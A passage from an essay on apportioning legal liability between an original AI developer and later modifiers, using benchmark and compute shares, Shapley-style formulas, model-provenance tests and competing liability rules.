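| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Moonshot's share if counted first | Moonshot's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 59% | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 77% | 88% |
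| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 88% | 94% |

Moonshot's share is far above 25 percent in every row, even when the calculation counts it first. The results also vary widely between tests of the same general skill. Moonshot's own reported score for Kimi K2.5 on the last test is 73.0, which would mean Cursor's training added less than one point. The first row probably favours Composer 2, because CursorBench is Cursor's own test and Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same tools the test uses.

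A base model's share of compute can also change when the model itself doesn't. Cursor's *Composer 2.5を発表*, a product page, reports that additional training used 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute, which leaves about 15 percent for the base. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from the same version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot's share fell from about 25 percent to about 15 percent only because Cursor did more training.

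For a small modifier, dividing damages by compute would make the opposite error and charge too little. M's fine-tune used 0.0003 percent as much compute as D's original training, so M would owe about $6,000 of the $2 billion. M's scaffolding would add nothing, because it involved no training. Yet M's work raised the success rate from 5 to 40 percent. Compute can roughly indicate how much effort a modifier made, and Cursor's training was well above the AI Act's one-third threshold. But a court shouldn't use compute to divide damages.

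It is harder to tell whether extra training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Cursor acknowledges research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, mostly does the latter. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says Cursor's training improved both the average attempt and the best of several attempts, which suggests that the model learned new ways to solve problems. If M's training had the same effect, D would have a better argument that M created the dangerous ability. This wouldn't prove it, though, since a model might need more than a few attempts to reveal an ability it already has.

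### Finding out which model came first

All these methods assume that everyone knows which base model M used. Composer 2's origin became public because users noticed references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. A criminal who altered an open model in private might leave no such clue, and the utility would have to identify the original developer before it could sue.

Researchers are developing several ways to check whether a model was built from a particular developer's model. Before release, a developer could train its model to memorise a secret random string, then later test whether a suspect model has memorised it too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead uses the order of the training examples. Developers shuffle these examples at random, and later ones partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones. If the traces in a suspect model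 match one developer's order, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Heavy retraining by a modifier might weaken the traces.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a test for cases in which investigators can only send text to the suspect model and read its answers. They need more access to the known model, including the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The method assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model or its interface to evade the test. This assumption is reasonable when investigators are checking whether a company has respected a licence, but much less so when they are dealing with an attacker who expects an investigation.

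Older methods of tracing a model's origins usually looked for a single parent, but a model can have several, either through a series of fine-tunes or through merging, which combines the weights of different models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore presents a method that produces a group of likely relatives and lets the investigator choose how confident to be that it includes all the true ones. In tests on 455 public models, the method met the chosen confidence level while keeping the groups small.

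At 95 percent confidence, the test could miss a true relative in one case out of twenty. If it also wrongly matched just 1 percent of unrelated models, comparing a suspect with 455 others would produce four or five false matches. A match is probably enough to justify demanding a company's training records, but ordering D to pay $2 billion on that evidence alone would be risky. The need for those records is another reason for the record-keeping duty that Zhang proposes.

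### Long chains, merging and distillation

A positive match also says nothing about how much each ancestor contributed. Suppose D's model succeeds 5 percent of the time, E's retraining raises this to 20 percent, and M's changes raise it to 40 percent. Ferey and Dehez's formula for a sequence divides each increase equally among the company that made it and all the companies before it:

- D pays for 5 + 15/2 + 20/3 = 19.2 points, or 47.9 percent.
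- E pays for 15/2 + 20/3 = 14.2 points, or 35.4 percent.
- M pays for 20/3 = 6.7 points, or 16.7 percent.

This assumes that M's changes would have had no effect on D's model without E's retraining. To check, the experts would have to test D's model with only M's changes. Testing every combination would take 7 experiments for three contributors and 1,023 for ten. Most of those combinations would be models that nobody had built.

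The shares also depend on how many companies did the work. In the original example with D and M, suppose M splits its fine-tuning and scaffolding into two separate companies, and neither part increases the danger without the other. The Shapley value now divides the harm among three parties, and D's share falls from 56.25 to 41.7 percent. A court would probably treat two companies with the same owner as one, but it would have to decide that before calculating the shares.

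Merging two models that different companies developed at the same time leaves no natural order between them. With distillation, a model trained on another's outputs can copy an ability without containing any of the older model's weights. Similar answers might then come from distillation, the same public training data, or two companies solving the same problem in similar ways. The ARCH Act includes distillation in its chain of development, so a court applying it might have to decide which explanation was true. It could also be unfair to hold the older model's developer liable for most of the harm if it had banned copying and another model could have served equally well as the teacher.

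### When a court needs the answer

The liability rule determines whether these difficulties delay the victim's payment. Under Trout's exclusive rule, the court would never divide the loss, because only the original developer could be liable. The court would still have to identify that developer, and if both D and E were frontier developers, the statute would have to specify which one counted as the original.

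Joint and several liability lets the victim collect before the defendants divide the liability among themselves. The utility collects $2 billion from D, and D then argues with the other defendants about their shares, as the bank did with the hospital trust. Under the ARCH Act, D and E would have this argument, and the court would apply the Act's factors for contribution. D and E could probably both afford the experts.

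Under several-only liability, a court must divide the harm before it can decide what each defendant owes. The table shows what happens if D and M are both liable, M has only $20 million, and the court assigns no share to U.

| D's share | Utility collects, several-only | Utility collects, joint and several | D's final cost, joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $270 million | $2 billion | $1.98 billion |
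| 56.25% | $1.145 billion | $2 billion | $1.98 billion |
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Under several-only liability, the choice of method changes the utility's compensation by more than $1.7 billion. Under joint and several liability, it changes D's final cost by at most $20 million, because D can't recover more than M has. An expensive dispute over percentages would then be worthwhile only if M were rich. If M had $5 billion, D could recover $1.75 billion if D's share were 12.5 percent, but only $875 million if it were 56.25 percent.

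Under negligence, the utility has to wait for the court to assign percentages of fault only if both companies were careless and the state limits each company's liability to its own share. If the law shielded D from liability, D would owe nothing, but in a state with that limit M might still argue that the court should subtract D's share from what M owes.

Under the European directive, the residents could collect from D without waiting for exact percentages, but the court would first have to decide whether the defect came from D's model or from changes outside D's control. If it wrongly blamed M's changes for a weakness that was already in the model, the residents would collect only $20 million of their $100 million.
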